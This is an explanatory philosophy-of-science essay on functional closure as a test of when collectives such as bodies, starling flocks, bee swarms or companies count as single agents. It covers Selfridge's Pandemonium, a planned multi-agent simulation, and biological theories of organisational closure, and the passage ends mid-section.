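# Functional closure: when a collective counts as a single agent, and how it differs from a flock or a swarm

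## When a group might count as one agent

Functional closure is a proposed test of when many interacting parts make up a single agent. Ionescu, Khan and colleagues put it forward in 2025 in *Minimum Viable Interiority*, a philosophy paper about artificial agents. Roughly, they hold that an individual is a collective whose parts act through one consolidated internal process, and that flocks and swarms have no such process.

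The question behind the test is much older and matters outside philosophy. If a group of friends commits a crime, a court can deal with each friend separately. Lewis-Martin (2022) argues in *What kinds of groups are group agents?* that when a corporation commits a crime, someone has to deal with the corporation as well as the people in it. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) raise the concern that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form a larger agent with goals that none of them has.

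Take four cases: a body, a flock of starlings, a honeybee swarm and a company. Which of them act as one?

A body consists of cells, and it makes, repairs and replaces its own tissues and organs. *Glycemia Regulation*, a paper on the control of blood sugar, describes how a body exchanges matter and energy with its surroundings to do this.

Starlings fly in large flocks that turn and change shape together without a leader. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) remarks that this coordination makes the flock seem to have "a mind of its own". The movement also protects the birds, because a falcon needs to single out one target, which is difficult when the birds keep changing places.

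In spring a honeybee queen leaves her nest with thousands of other bees, and they settle nearby in a hanging cluster, usually on a branch. Scouts search for a new home, and those that find a candidate return and perform a waggle dance that signals where the site is and how good it is. Other scouts may then inspect the site and dance for it too. Scouts also give stop signals to bees dancing for rival sites, and the swarm chooses a site once enough scouts have committed to it, according to *Psychophysical Laws and the Superorganism*. After hours or days of this, the swarm flies off together. Most of the bees never visit a site, yet swarms consistently agree on the best one, as *How Approaches to Animal Swarm Intelligence Can Improve the Study of Collective Intelligence in Human Teams* points out.

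A company has staff, directors, rules and accounts, and it carries on as people join and leave. Lewis-Martin observes that nothing fundamental changed for Apple when Steve Jobs died.

Most people would readily count a body as one agent, but a swarm is a harder case. *Responsiveness to inhibitory signals changes as a function of colony size* notes that researchers have long compared a honeybee colony to a multicellular organism, with bees in the place of cells. Each bee acts only on information close at hand, but that alone can't rule out counting the swarm as one agent, because a cell in a body also responds to its immediate surroundings.

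### Agents, collectives and group agents

An agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them in a way that goals can explain. The sensing and acting part of this definition comes from a 1995 textbook by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) quotes their definition alongside others that put goals first. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives a stricter definition with three conditions: an agent has states that represent how things are, has states that specify how it would like things to be, and can act on its environment on the basis of both. His example is a man who wants tea, believes there is tea in the kitchen, and goes there.

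The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a test for agency that can be applied to a company, even though nobody can find a belief by looking inside one. Under this test, something is an agent if treating it as if it had beliefs and desires yields many useful predictions. Dennett called this taking the "intentional stance". Complex animals pass, while a volcano or the solar system fails because physics predicts those better.

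Philosophers disagree about how much passing the test proves. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that anyone who takes the test seriously should count success as at least good evidence of real agency. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) treats the stance as optional and adds that one system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many different ways. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that any component behaves rationally if its supposed goal ranks every outcome equally. Such a goal yields no predictions that could turn out false, so the test is only informative if the goals favour some outcomes over others.

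Dennett's test also looks only at behaviour, whereas functional closure concerns what happens inside the group, so the two can give different results. If an observer could predict a flock well by treating it as one animal avoiding a hawk, the flock would pass Dennett's test even if nothing inside it were consolidated.

A collective is any set of interacting members, whether or not the set is itself an agent. Some writers use the word more narrowly. In his survey for computer scientists, *Artificial Collective Intelligence Engineering*, Casadei (2023) applies it to groups of largely similar members, such as crowds, flocks and swarms, and distinguishes these from composites, whose differing parts have particular functions. An organisation could be either on his account. The broad sense suits comparing starlings with companies because it leaves open whether specialised parts affect agency.

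A group agent is a collective that is itself an agent, with goals and beliefs that belong to it and not only to its members. List counts firms, courts and states as group agents, but not the pedestrians who happen to be on a street, or workers on strike. Strikers coordinate and may share an intention, but he locates the agency in each worker. Lewis-Martin similarly distinguishes a corporation from a reading group, whose actions depend entirely on what its members want to do together. On both views, cooperation isn't enough to make a group an agent. List also allows for deep conflict among the members of a group agent, as long as explaining the group's behaviour still requires treating it as an agent.

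### Sums, patterns and internal processes

People often confuse three different sources of group behaviour. One is the simple addition of what each member does. Each year organisers in Chicago drop more than 75,000 rubber ducks into the river for a race, and the ducks move downstream in what looks like a flock. *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms* (Vega and Nowzari, 2025) uses the race as an example of group motion in which the members have no agency. The ducks don't steer, so knowing what the current does to each one is enough to predict how the whole group will move.

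A flock of starlings differs from a group that counts as one agent because each bird adjusts to other birds. The flock's shape comes from many of these local adjustments, and no bird needs any idea of the shape.

Behaviour can also pass through a consolidated internal process, in which the parts contribute to a single result that then directs the whole. For example, a company's board hears conflicting advice and votes, and the staff carry out the decision. The process has to take place inside the group. In a drone show, another of Vega and Nowzari's examples, hundreds of drones form a picture of a bird. If the drones only follow routes that a designer planned in advance, their movements were consolidated outside the group.

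Appearance is a poor guide to which of these is at work. Vega and Nowzari describe six evenly spaced dots moving round a circle at constant speed. The dots might be points on one rigid rotating object, or separate objects that an outside force pushes round. They might also be robots that sense only whether another robot is in view, and turn one way if so and the other way if not, or robots with a more elaborate controller for circling a target and keeping their distance from their neighbours. The recorded paths are the same in every case, so Vega and Nowzari conclude that the paths alone can't establish whether the dots are a swarm.

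That conclusion applies to passive watching, but interfering with the group would separate some of the possibilities. If an experimenter holds one dot still, a rigid object stops altogether, separate objects moved by an outside force keep going, and robots that sense one another may rearrange themselves. Functional closure is a claim about internal organisation, so an experiment that disturbs the group tests it much better than a film of the group does.

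### What "closure" can mean

In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) list eight related notions of closure, including operational, semantic and metabolic closure. They complain that writers confuse closure in living things with mere feedback or self-organisation. The differences among these notions that affect group agency concern maintenance, prediction and boundaries.

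In biology, organisational closure means that the parts of a system maintain one another. Japyassú, Neco and Nunes-Neto (2021), in *Minimal Organizational Requirements for the Ascription of Animal Personality to Social Groups*, use the example of a bee. Its gut digests the food that keeps its wings working, and its wings carry it to the food that its gut needs. They contrast this with a sealed glass bottle, half full of water, standing in the sun. The water evaporates, condenses at the top and falls again in a loop, but it does nothing to maintain the glass or the sun, and without them the loop stops.

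A system can be closed in this sense and still depend on things outside it. A plant's roots, stems and leaves sustain one another, but the plant also depends on sunlight, which it does nothing to sustain. Lewis-Martin uses this example to separate what belongs to a system from what merely enables it. *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* similarly describes organisms in general as closed in their organisation, even though energy and matter flow through them.

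Closure can also mean that a group's own past predicts its future as well as full knowledge of its members would. Theorists call this informational closure. A working clock has it, because someone who knows what the hands show now can forecast what they will show in an hour, and inspecting the gears wouldn't improve the forecast. But the gears don't repair or replace one another, so a system can be informationally closed without maintaining itself.

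Finally, closure can mean a boundary against the environment. A small rock has one. Lewis-Martin notes that when someone kicks the rock, all of it moves and the ground stays put. A boundary can also be statistical, such as a Markov blanket, which is a set of states that screens off the inside of a system from the outside. A rock isn't an agent, so a boundary by itself is little evidence of agency.

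The functional closure proposal borrows from biology and then makes a claim closer to the one about prediction. Ionescu and colleagues build on the idea of parts that maintain one another, but what they assert of a closed layer is that events within the layer explain its behaviour. The clock suggests a difficulty. If self-prediction and self-maintenance can come apart, evidence for one in living things is not automatically evidence for the other in a company or an artificial agent. (Explaining and predicting aren't quite the same either.)

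### Measuring the group level

Any test of whether a group level is self-contained needs a description of that level. Such a description, called a coarse-graining, replaces the members' states with fewer group-level states. Average speed and centre of mass are common examples for moving groups. If three scout bees each favour site A or site B, there are eight possible patterns of opinion. Recording only which site has the majority reduces these to two.

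Coarse-graining, which merges detailed states into broader ones, always loses information. For example, votes of 3–0 and 2–1 for A both become "A". If one scout is about to change her mind, the 2–1 majority may flip but the 3–0 majority can't, so an observer who knows only the majority will forecast less accurately than one who knows the count. Whether a group level looks self-contained therefore depends partly on who chose the coarse-graining and how they chose it.

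Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. The unit is the bit, the amount of uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If a second coin always copies the first, seeing one removes all doubt about the other, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If the coins are independent, it is 0. In general, the mutual information between X and Y is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand and H(X | Y) is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing Y. Suppose the three scouts choose by fair coin tosses. The majority is then uncertain by 1 bit. A single scout agrees with the majority three times in four, and seeing her choice leaves about 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so she supplies about 0.19 bits. All three scouts together supply the whole bit.

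Sometimes the members taken singly reveal nothing. Synergy is information about something that several sources give jointly and none gives alone. The standard example is exclusive-or, a rule that returns 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match:

| First bit | Second bit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and the result is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing one toss leaves the result equally likely to be 0 or 1, so either toss alone gives 0 bits of information about the result, while both together give 1 bit. A researcher who studied the members of a group one at a time would miss this kind of dependence, called synergy. But synergy doesn't prove agency, since two coins and a rule for comparing them have it.

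### Kinds of evidence

Much of the case for group agents rests on argument. Christian List argues that social scientists can't explain how firms behave without treating them as agents, and that we have provisional reason to accept as real whatever our best explanations can't do without. This makes clear what a skeptic has to deny, but it can't establish the factual premise about firms or settle whether a particular flock counts as an agent.

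Mathematics can prove what follows from a definition, such as whether a detailed model of several decision-makers can be faithfully summarized as one. Whether starlings fit the model is a separate question. Simulations show that certain rules are enough to produce a pattern. For example, the robots with the one-bit sensor can form a circle, so a circle doesn't require a plan, but real animals may form circles in a different way.

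In field and laboratory studies, some animals are easier to study than others. *The neglected bee trees* explains that scout bees dance on the surface of the cluster, where an observer can read the dances and learn which sites are under consideration. Researchers can therefore observe part of the swarm's decision process. With a starling flock, they can record the motion but have to infer the rule that each bird follows.

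Case analysis checks a criterion against a known group. Because the analyst picks the cases, a match is weak support for the criterion, and the method is better at catching bad criteria. Japyassú and colleagues give an example. Biologists often attribute personality to an animal, or to a whole colony, when its behaviour differs from that of others in a stable and repeatable way. By that criterion, the Homeostat, a simple electronic device with four coupled units, also has a personality, because it returns to balance after a disturbance, and differently adjusted Homeostats would do so at different speeds that are stable and repeatable.

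## The functional closure proposal and its layered agents

Ionescu and colleagues arrived at functional closure by asking what someone would have to add to a group of parts to get one individual, if intelligence always comes from many parts working together. Their answer is a thought experiment with a plan for a computer simulation. They report no experimental results, so for now the case for functional closure depends on whether the design makes sense.

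### Starting from collectives

The assumption about intelligence comes from Falandays, Kaaronen and colleagues (2023), in *All intelligence is collective intelligence*. They argue that in animal groups, bodies, brains, small human groups, cultures and evolution, intelligent behaviour comes from parts that cooperate and compete using only local information. A young human brain, for example, produces more neurons than it will keep and prunes them as they compete for input. Brain regions also form temporary networks, some within milliseconds, without a central controller. They ask what is left to call individual intelligence if every apparent individual works like this.

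Falandays and colleagues discuss the cellular slime mould, whose cells forage and reproduce separately while food lasts. When the food runs out, the cells gather into a slug-like body that has a front and a back, responds to light and warmth, and can migrate. The researchers conclude that "individual" and "collective" are two ends of a continuum, and that a group's place on it depends on how much its parts rely on one another.

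They call the claim that all intelligence is collective pragmatic rather than metaphysical, and they accept talk of individual intelligence where it is useful. Ionescu and colleagues go further, treating the claim as true and reasoning from it. I doubt the difference matters much, since anyone can ask how to build an individual out of parts whether or not the claim is true.

The goal of the functional closure proposal is to build interiority in a fairly modest sense, as privileged access to internal states that drive action, with no claim about consciousness. A poker player can consult her plan to bluff, and the plan drives her bets, but the other players see only the bets. The proposal also borrows from the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who described thinking as a dialogue in which one person both asks and answers. Other people don't see the dialogue and meet a single person.

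The proposal starts with the non-player character, a video game figure controlled by software. It compares this character to the philosopher David Chalmers's "zombie", an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious human but experiences nothing. A game character is a much cruder version, but a designer can inspect its workings, add parts and watch what changes. Even simple characters have several processes competing to control one body. In *The Sims*, a game about running households, each character has various needs and picks the action that will make it happiest.

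### Selfridge's pandemonium

To organise such competition, they turn to Pandemonium, a design by Oliver Selfridge, an early artificial intelligence researcher. He presented it at a conference in Teddington, England, in 1958, and told Husbands in *An Interview with Oliver Selfridge* that the name came from Milton's *Paradise Lost*.

Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, wanted a machine that could recognise patterns nobody could fully specify in advance. One example was a typewriter that takes dictation, though he didn't claim to have solved that problem. He divided the work among many parts running in parallel, partly because data is often easier to handle that way. He also thought engineers could modify a set of nearly independent modules more easily than a machine in which everything immediately affects everything else.

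He called the parts demons and imagined them shouting. Suppose the machine has to read a printed R. An image demon records the picture. Feature demons then each check it for one feature, such as a vertical stroke, a loop or a slanting leg, and shout if they find it. Cognitive demons, one for each letter, then shout louder the better the features match their letter. Finally, a decision demon picks the loudest.

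In a toy version of the competition, each letter demon's volume is the number of its features that are present minus the number that are missing. R has a stroke, a loop and a leg, while P has only the stroke and the loop. Given an R, the R demon scores 3 and the P demon scores 2, so the machine reads R. Given a P, the R demon scores 2 − 1 = 1 and the P demon scores 2, so it reads P. If a smudge hides the leg of an R, the machine reads P. People tend to confuse the same pairs of letters.

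The machine can also learn from a mistake by adjusting how much each feature counts towards each letter, so a slanting leg might come to count against P. Learning mattered a great deal to Selfridge, who presented pandemonium as a process that could improve itself. Nearly fifty years later he told Husbands that the idea was powerful and that "people like it, but nobody uses it".

### From reading letters to acting

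Ionescu and colleagues keep the layers and the final choice, leave out the learning, and replace the letter with an action. Their simplest agent is a single model that takes in a situation and produces a response. The next has two models that respond independently and a selector that turns their competing responses into one action.

When a guard in a video game hears a noise, one model might output "raise the alarm" and the other "hide". If the selector selects the alarm, the player sees the guard raise it and sees no sign that hiding was an option.

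A designer can then stack these arrangements so that each layer's output becomes material for the layer above. Ionescu and colleagues say that models within a layer "intra-act", while closed systems "inter-act" with each other, including across levels. Two guards talking would be inter-acting, while the alarm and hiding models inside one guard would be intra-acting. The top layer contains all the others and presents them to the world as a single whole.

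Ionescu and colleagues take the biological idea of closure from Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio and extend it to what they call psychological self-maintenance. Their central claim is that only events within a closed layer explain what that layer does. They mean a constitutive explanation, which describes how a thing's organisation produces its behaviour rather than the history of causes that led to it.

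In the guard's case, the top layer's explanation would be that the selector had two proposals and preferred the alarm. Why one model proposed the alarm is a separate question, and answering it requires looking inside that model. Neither answer requires tracing every computation from the noise to the siren.

This is reasonable, but "only" is too strong. If the noise had been quieter, both models might have proposed carrying on as normal, and the selector would have had no alarm to choose. So the top layer's behavior depends on events below it and outside the guard. A weaker claim still stands, which is that once someone knows the proposals, knowing how the models produced them doesn't further explain the choice. This claim also has the advantage that researchers can test it mathematically.

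The guard also shows little sign of self-maintenance. The alarm model doesn't keep the hiding model running, and the selector repairs neither. The design has the layered organisation of living things but lacks the mutual upkeep that led biologists to speak of closure. In the agents Ionescu and colleagues describe, the programmer puts the boundaries between layers in place, and nothing the components do preserves them. This counts against the reply that the layers maintain those boundaries themselves, which Ionescu and colleagues could make, since they write of "collective self-maintenance of causal boundaries".

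### Individuals, flocks and organisations

Ionescu and colleagues say that the individual is greater than the sum of its collectives, reversing the common saying that a collective is greater than the sum of its individuals. They mean that an individual consists of layers, each a collective, and that describing the layers one by one would leave out what the whole does.

The reversal is less radical than it sounds. If an individual is itself a collective, then an individual that exceeds its parts is also a collective that exceeds its parts, which is the slogan they set out to oppose. They also never define the "sum". Their more useful point is that the individual still has a role in explanation even if it is made of collectives at every level. They call this position compatibilist and say that it doesn't undermine research on collective intelligence.

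Ionescu and colleagues call flocks and swarms open and expect a functionally closed individual to behave differently from a swarm, but they offer no observations of birds or insects in support. On their account, a starling may well be closed, with many layers inside it, while the flock is open because nothing combines the birds' separate tendencies into one output for the flock.

They also suggest that some organisations might be individuals, but they don't develop the idea. An obvious candidate is a company whose board votes on conflicting advice. Whether the board does the same job as the guard's selector depends on what a selector has to do, which the proposal leaves vague.

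### Counting levels and components

The number of levels in an agent is λ (lambda). In the planned design each selector oversees two components, so the top level has one component, the next has two, the next four, and so on. The total for one agent is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(λ−1) = 2^λ − 1,

and N agents need N(2^λ − 1) components.

| Levels (λ) | Components in one agent | Components in ten agents |
|---|---|---|
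| 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 30 |
| 3 | 7 | 70 |
| 4 | 15 | 150 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |

The total roughly doubles with each level, so Ionescu and colleagues accept that deep agents are mostly theoretical. But the total doubles because they chose two components per selector. With three per selector, the totals for one to three levels would be 1, 4 and 13. The formula gives the size of a particular design and has no bearing on how much organisation an individual needs.

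Confusingly, Ionescu and colleagues also use λ for the "minimum viable interiority constant", the number of levels at which interiority first appears. An agent can have any number of levels, but this constant is supposed to be a fixed number that has yet to be discovered.

### The planned experiment

To look for functional closure, Ionescu and colleagues propose a simulation in Concordia, an open-source library from Google DeepMind in which characters driven by language models interact in a simulated world. In the baseline, each of N agents has one component, a language model that makes its decisions. The agents interact with each other but have no internal exchanges. In the second version, two components in each agent process what it senses, and a selector chooses the most appropriate response. In the third, each agent has seven components, of which the lower ones pick out basic patterns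 and the middle ones combine them. Everything else about the scenarios stays the same, so any difference in behaviour should come from the added levels.

They argued that this was worth building because components with separate, designed roles are easier to interpret than a modern neural network, even though the network already processes information in layers. An experimenter could read what each component proposed and what the selector did with it, which is much harder inside a single network.

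The functional closure proposal includes three measures for later work. Decision opacity concerns how well an observer could predict the agent's behaviour from its external inputs. The density of internal interaction is the complexity of the exchanges between the agent's subsystems. The coherence of its self-model is how consistently the agent represents itself. Together these might show when an agent has reached the threshold, but none has a formula yet.

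Ionescu and colleagues do not report running the experiment and list it as a next step. No later run seems to have been published.

Anyone who does run it will need extra controls, because going from two levels to three also increases the agent's components from three to seven. A change in behaviour could therefore come from the added computation rather than the depth. One control would be a two-level agent with one selector over six other components, which also makes seven. Comparing it with the three-level agent would separate the two explanations.

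A bigger gap is that the plan doesn't test the contrast with flocks. In every version, the N agents form a group with no selector over it, and only the agents' internal structure changes. A direct test would use the same components in two conditions. In one, they would feed a selector that controls a single body. In the other, each would control its own body and respond to its neighbours. If closure matters in the way proposed, the two groups should differ in more than the number of bodies.

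### Does the design produce an individual?

Ionescu and colleagues count their baseline agent, which has one component, as having one level of functional closure. This is odd because functional closure is about interacting parts, and a lone component has no other part to interact with. They also count inconsistently, giving the three-component agent two levels in the main text but one layer of closure in a caption. The caption's count is better because a lone component would then have no closure. On that count, an agent with k layers of closure would need 2^(k+1) − 1 components.

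They could instead keep the original count and reply that one level was never enough, since interiority requires λ levels. But then depth, rather than closure, distinguishes an individual from a simple program, and the distinction depends heavily on the value of λ.

Ionescu and colleagues don't derive or estimate a value for the threshold. When a change is abrupt, as when water boils, people can often find the threshold by measurement without deriving it first, but the proposal gives no reason to expect an abrupt change between, say, three levels and four. Ionescu and colleagues call interiority "scalar", which suggests that it comes in degrees, as individuality does for Falandays and colleagues. If all three measures rose smoothly, a researcher would have to choose where to put the threshold.

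Opacity has a different problem, because an agent can be hard to predict without being unified. If one model proposes the alarm and the other proposes hiding whenever the guard hears a noise, and the selector tosses a fair coin, an observer who knows every external input is still uncertain about the action by 1 bit. That is the maximum for a choice between two options. If the selector instead weighs both proposals and always makes the same choice in the same situation, the uncertainty falls to 0. The coin-tossing guard scores higher on decision opacity, although the other guard is the better candidate for a single agent. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a stack with many layers might be less predictable simply because it contains more models.

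Ionescu and colleagues have a fair answer to part of this. They say that sealing off an agent's internal states is necessary but not sufficient for interiority, and opacity is only one of their measures. The coherence of the self-model won't help much. They observe that language models can already maintain a consistent persona, so an agent with one component might score well on this measure from the start. The remaining measure, the density of internal interaction, is the closest to what closure is about but also the least clearly defined.

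Interiority is supposed to mean privileged access to one's own states, yet Ionescu and colleagues say that each added level makes decisions harder both to see from outside and to introspect. An agent that can't look inside itself doesn't obviously have privileged access to anything. Perhaps the access belongs to the selector, which receives proposals that no outsider sees, even if the agent could never report them. People also act on mental processes they can't describe. But on this reading, even very simple systems have interiority. A washing machine's controller reads a water sensor hidden inside the drum and acts on the reading, though few people would call the machine an individual for that reason.

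### What a selector has to do

The proposal therefore depends mostly on the selector, which Ionescu and colleagues credit with producing the unity of the individual. They compare it to the "interpreter", a system that the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux located in the brain's left hemisphere and that combines conscious and unconscious experience into one account. They propose that selection gives rise to a self-model in a similar way, but they don't explain how choosing between proposals would do this.

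A selector might not consolidate anything. If the guard's selector always passes on the alarm model's proposal, deleting the hiding model would not change the guard's behavior. The agent's design would include three components and two levels, but the agent would behave like the alarm model alone.

The best reply is that a selector can choose one part's output and still draw on all the parts. In the letter example, the R demon wins with a score of 3 because the P demon has only 2. If the P demon had scored 4, R would have lost. The decision demon outputs a single letter, but which letter depends on every score. This seems to me a sound defence of selectors that compare proposals. It also suggests a simple check, which is to vary the strength of one component's proposal while holding the rest fixed and see whether the action ever changes. The functional closure proposal ought to require selectors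 to pass some check of this kind.

Comparing proposals at one moment still doesn't make an agent coherent over time. A guard who raises the alarm, then hides, then goes out to greet the intruder has a working selector but no discernible aim. Selfridge came to think that purpose was what AI most lacked, and he told Husbands that control depends on a whole structure of purposes. Someone who has hurt his right hand picks up his coffee with the left without thinking, because his purpose is to get the coffee to his mouth and the hand is only a means. Selfridge wanted machines with several purposes at different levels, each with its own way of judging success. In the Concordia plan, the selector picks the "most appropriate" response, which leaves open what the response should be appropriate to. If an agent is a system whose actions can be explained by goals, the design needs a goal to judge responses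 by, and a language model acting as selector would probably supply one from its own training or instructions. The collective's unity would then come from that single component, and the components below it would only advise it.

The selector that Ionescu and colleagues place on top also fits poorly with the collective view of intelligence they start from. Falandays and colleagues reject the idea of a central executive in the brain, because an executive that picks the right team for a task would already have to understand the task. That would put a small intelligent agent inside the head and leave its intelligence unexplained.

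The functional closure proposal can avoid the conflict if selection doesn't need a separate part. Falandays and colleagues describe models of the mind in which rival options inhibit each other until one prevails, producing a single output without any part having to understand the task. This would suit the proposal, except that honeybee scouts seem to do something similar with their stop signals. A swarm choosing a home may therefore have a selector if selection can be spread across the parts. If an individual instead needs a separate component that chooses, the human brain doesn't qualify on Falandays and colleagues' account.

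Depth could distinguish a brain from a swarm. A brain may have many layers of selection where a swarm has one or two, and the threshold could fall between them. But this answer requires a value for λ and a way to count layers in animals, which nobody designed.

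## Organisational closure in living things

Ionescu and colleagues borrowed the idea of closure from biologists who were trying to explain how a living thing persists. A cell's molecules constantly wear out, but the cell persists because its parts maintain one another.

### Three earlier accounts

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described living things as autopoietic, or self-producing. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components that carry out those processes and marks the system off from its surroundings. A rock is different, because its pieces survive when it breaks. Rubin and colleagues point out that Maturana held that the molecules in a cell interact only locally and are "blind to the consequences to which they give rise", as starlings are to the shape of their flock.

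Montévil and Mossio (2015) argue in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* that autopoiesis leaves closure too vague. Nature is full of circular chains of events, but Maturana and Varela didn't specify which parts of a living thing form the circle or how it differs from other circular chains.

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen started from a regress. A catalyst turns a raw material into a product, but something has to make the catalyst, something else has to make that, and so on. In 1958 he began to describe systems that stop the regress by making all their own makers. He used Aristotle's term "efficient cause" for whatever brings about a change, as opposed to the material that changes, and argued that organisms are exactly the material systems that produce their own efficient causes. Montévil and Mossio accept much of this but find it hard to apply, because Rosen gives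 little guidance on how to identify the efficient causes in a real cell.

Stuart Kauffman, another theoretical biologist, added energy to the account. He defined work as the constrained release of energy. In an engine, hot gas does useful work only because a cylinder and piston direct its expansion. Unlike an engine, a cell builds the structures that direct its energy, and it uses the resulting work to build more of them. Kauffman called this a work-constraint cycle.

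### What counts as a constraint

Montévil and Mossio combine Rosen's self-made makers with Kauffman's cylinder. In their account a constraint is something that changes how a process goes while the process leaves it unchanged. More exactly, suppose a process turns A into B. Then C is a constraint on that process, at a time scale τ (tau), if both of these hold:

1. The process goes differently under C's influence than it would without it.
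2. The features of C that make this difference stay the same, at time scale τ, as the process runs.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. They carry oxygen, which would otherwise merely diffuse, to the neighbourhood of every cell, and they keep their shape as it passes through. An enzyme also qualifies, because it speeds up a reaction and comes out of it in its original state. The fuel in a heart muscle doesn't qualify, because each beat uses some of it up. The heart's structure does, because it constrains the flow of energy in a heartbeat and is much the same afterwards.

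The definition of a constraint has to include a time scale because nothing in a body stays unchanged forever. An enzyme changes over short intervals, as it binds to other molecules during the reaction, and eventually it breaks down. It is a constraint only at the scale in between, over which the whole reaction takes place.

Since constraints wear out, something has to repair or replace them. Montévil and Mossio say that one constraint depends on another if the second constrains a process that produces features the first needs to work. Enzymes, for example, depend on ribosomes, the cell's protein-building machinery, and on the messenger RNA that specifies their sequence. Both shape the new protein without being used up in building it.

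### Closing the loop

A set of constraints is closed if every member depends directly on another member and has another member that depends on it. Montévil and Mossio call the closure strict if the set cannot be split into two closed sets, which prevents two unconnected organisms from counting as one system. Moreno and Mossio based a wider theory of biological autonomy on this idea, and Ionescu and colleagues extend their version.

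A simplified cell shows how the definition works. Its membrane keeps the enzymes close enough together to work, and the enzymes make the molecules that repair the membrane. Drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each part to the part it supports, this is membrane → enzymes → membrane. We can extend the example by placing the cell in a glass dish, where it leaves a trail of slime.

| Constraint | What maintains it | What it helps maintain | In the closed set? |
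|---|---|---|---|
| Glass dish | Nothing in the cell | The membrane, by holding water around it | No |
| Membrane | The enzymes | The enzymes | Yes |
| Enzymes | The membrane | The membrane | Yes |
| Slime trail | The enzymes | Nothing in the cell | No |

The cell can't live without the dish, but the dish isn't part of the cell, just as sunlight isn't part of a plant. Like the water in the sealed bottle, the water cycle isn't closed, because it does nothing to maintain the ground and the sun that direct it.

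Time scales also limit how a closed loop can be put together. Each constraint in the loop is maintained by a process that runs at the next constraint's time scale. The loop ends at the scale where it started, so the scales can't get slower at every step. Unless they are all equal, a faster process has to sustain a slower one somewhere in the loop, and the reverse has to happen somewhere else. Montévil and Mossio's example of a faster process sustaining a slower one is an enzyme that helps bone harden, which takes much longer than making the enzyme. To show that a body is closed, an observer therefore has to follow it long enough to see the slow parts renewed.

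Brown and Vittadello (2025), in *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, restated the definition using graph theory. Each point in their graphs is a process, and an arrow runs from one process to another if the second wouldn't be happening without the first and the two physically interact. A graph is closed if every point has at least one arrow coming in and at least one going out.

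They prove that every closed graph contains a cycle. From any process, we can step back to one that enables it, and keep stepping back. Each process is enabled by at least one process, and there are only finitely many, so we eventually reach one we have already visited. They call a closed graph strictly closed if it contains no smaller closed graph. Since a cycle is itself closed, a strictly closed graph can't contain anything besides its cycle, so the strictly closed graphs are exactly the cycles.

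This makes closure easy to look for, but "strictly" now means something different. Suppose the membrane also supports a set of pumps that support it in return. The cell then has two loops that share the membrane. Montévil and Mossio would call it strictly closed, because the membrane can belong to only one set, so the cell can't be split into two closed sets. Brown and Vittadello would not, because it contains a smaller loop. Real organisms also have many loops that share the same membranes, ribosomes and blood vessels, so finding a cycle doesn't tell you where the individual ends. Montévil and Mossio attribute closure only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints that anyone can identify. A heart and lungs depend on each other, but only the whole set of organs counts as closed.

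### Influence and maintenance in a flock

The significance of a cycle in a graph depends on what the arrows stand for. If an arrow means only that one bird affects another, a graph of a flock has plenty of cycles. Starling A turns, its neighbour B adjusts, and A then adjusts to B. Two drivers hooting at each other would also form a cycle. Brown and Vittadello accept that candles, tornadoes and the water cycle contain closed cycles of processes, and say that their graphs don't separate living things from non-living ones.

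Arrows of maintenance are much rarer in a flock. Bird B's own organs keep its wings working, even if bird A flies away. Many of the arrows of influence between individual birds are weak by Brown and Vittadello's standard, because a starling that loses one neighbour can steer by the others.

Protection from predators is the best candidate for maintenance. The crowd helps keep its members alive by confusing falcons, and those members make up the crowd. The crowd also looks like a constraint, because it changes how the attack goes, and the crowding and mixing that confuse the falcon may well last throughout the attack even though individual birds move about.

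The membrane in the example works by keeping enzymes from drifting away, so the flock's contribution can't be dismissed just because it prevents damage and doesn't repair anything. There are two better reasons to think the contribution is weak. First, enzymes scatter without a membrane, whereas a starling on its own only runs a greater risk of being eaten. Second, the flock's help is indirect. Montévil and Mossio discuss a human group in which some members hunt and others cook. They presume that the dependence on hunting is indirect, because other processes have to follow the hunt before anyone's body benefits, so they deny the group strict closure. An escape from a falcon is similar, since the bird's own body still has to do all the work of maintaining its wings.

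So flocks have some mutual maintenance, but far less than the birds do. This supports a contrast between a starling and its flock. Ionescu and colleagues base the contrast on different grounds, which concern whether the flock has a single output.

### Does an agent made of cells need a centre?

Closure isn't enough for agency. Montévil and Mossio say that a closed system need not be an organism, and they suggest that ecosystems might also be closed. Arnellos and Moreno (2015), in *Multicellular agency*, ask what else a group of cells needs in order to act as one. They distinguish the processes that build and maintain a body from the actions by which the body changes its surroundings for its own benefit. They argue that in an agent the two depend on each other, because the body governs its actions and those actions help maintain it.

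The first of the four cases compared is the soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus*, which hunts in packs of about 100,000 cells. The cells surround other microbes and digest them together. All the cells are the same kind, and each moves according to the chemicals and neighbours it detects nearby, so the hunt is the net result of many separate movements.

*Volvox*, a spherical green alga, has about 2,000 cells that beat their whip-like flagella to swim towards light. The cells don't seem to communicate. Their positions coordinate them, with the most light-sensitive cells at the front and all the flagella beating towards the back. This arrangement is efficient but fixed for the adult's life, and *Volvox* can do little that its single-celled relatives can't.

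Each trap on a Venus flytrap works independently, so one can be digesting a fly while another stands open.

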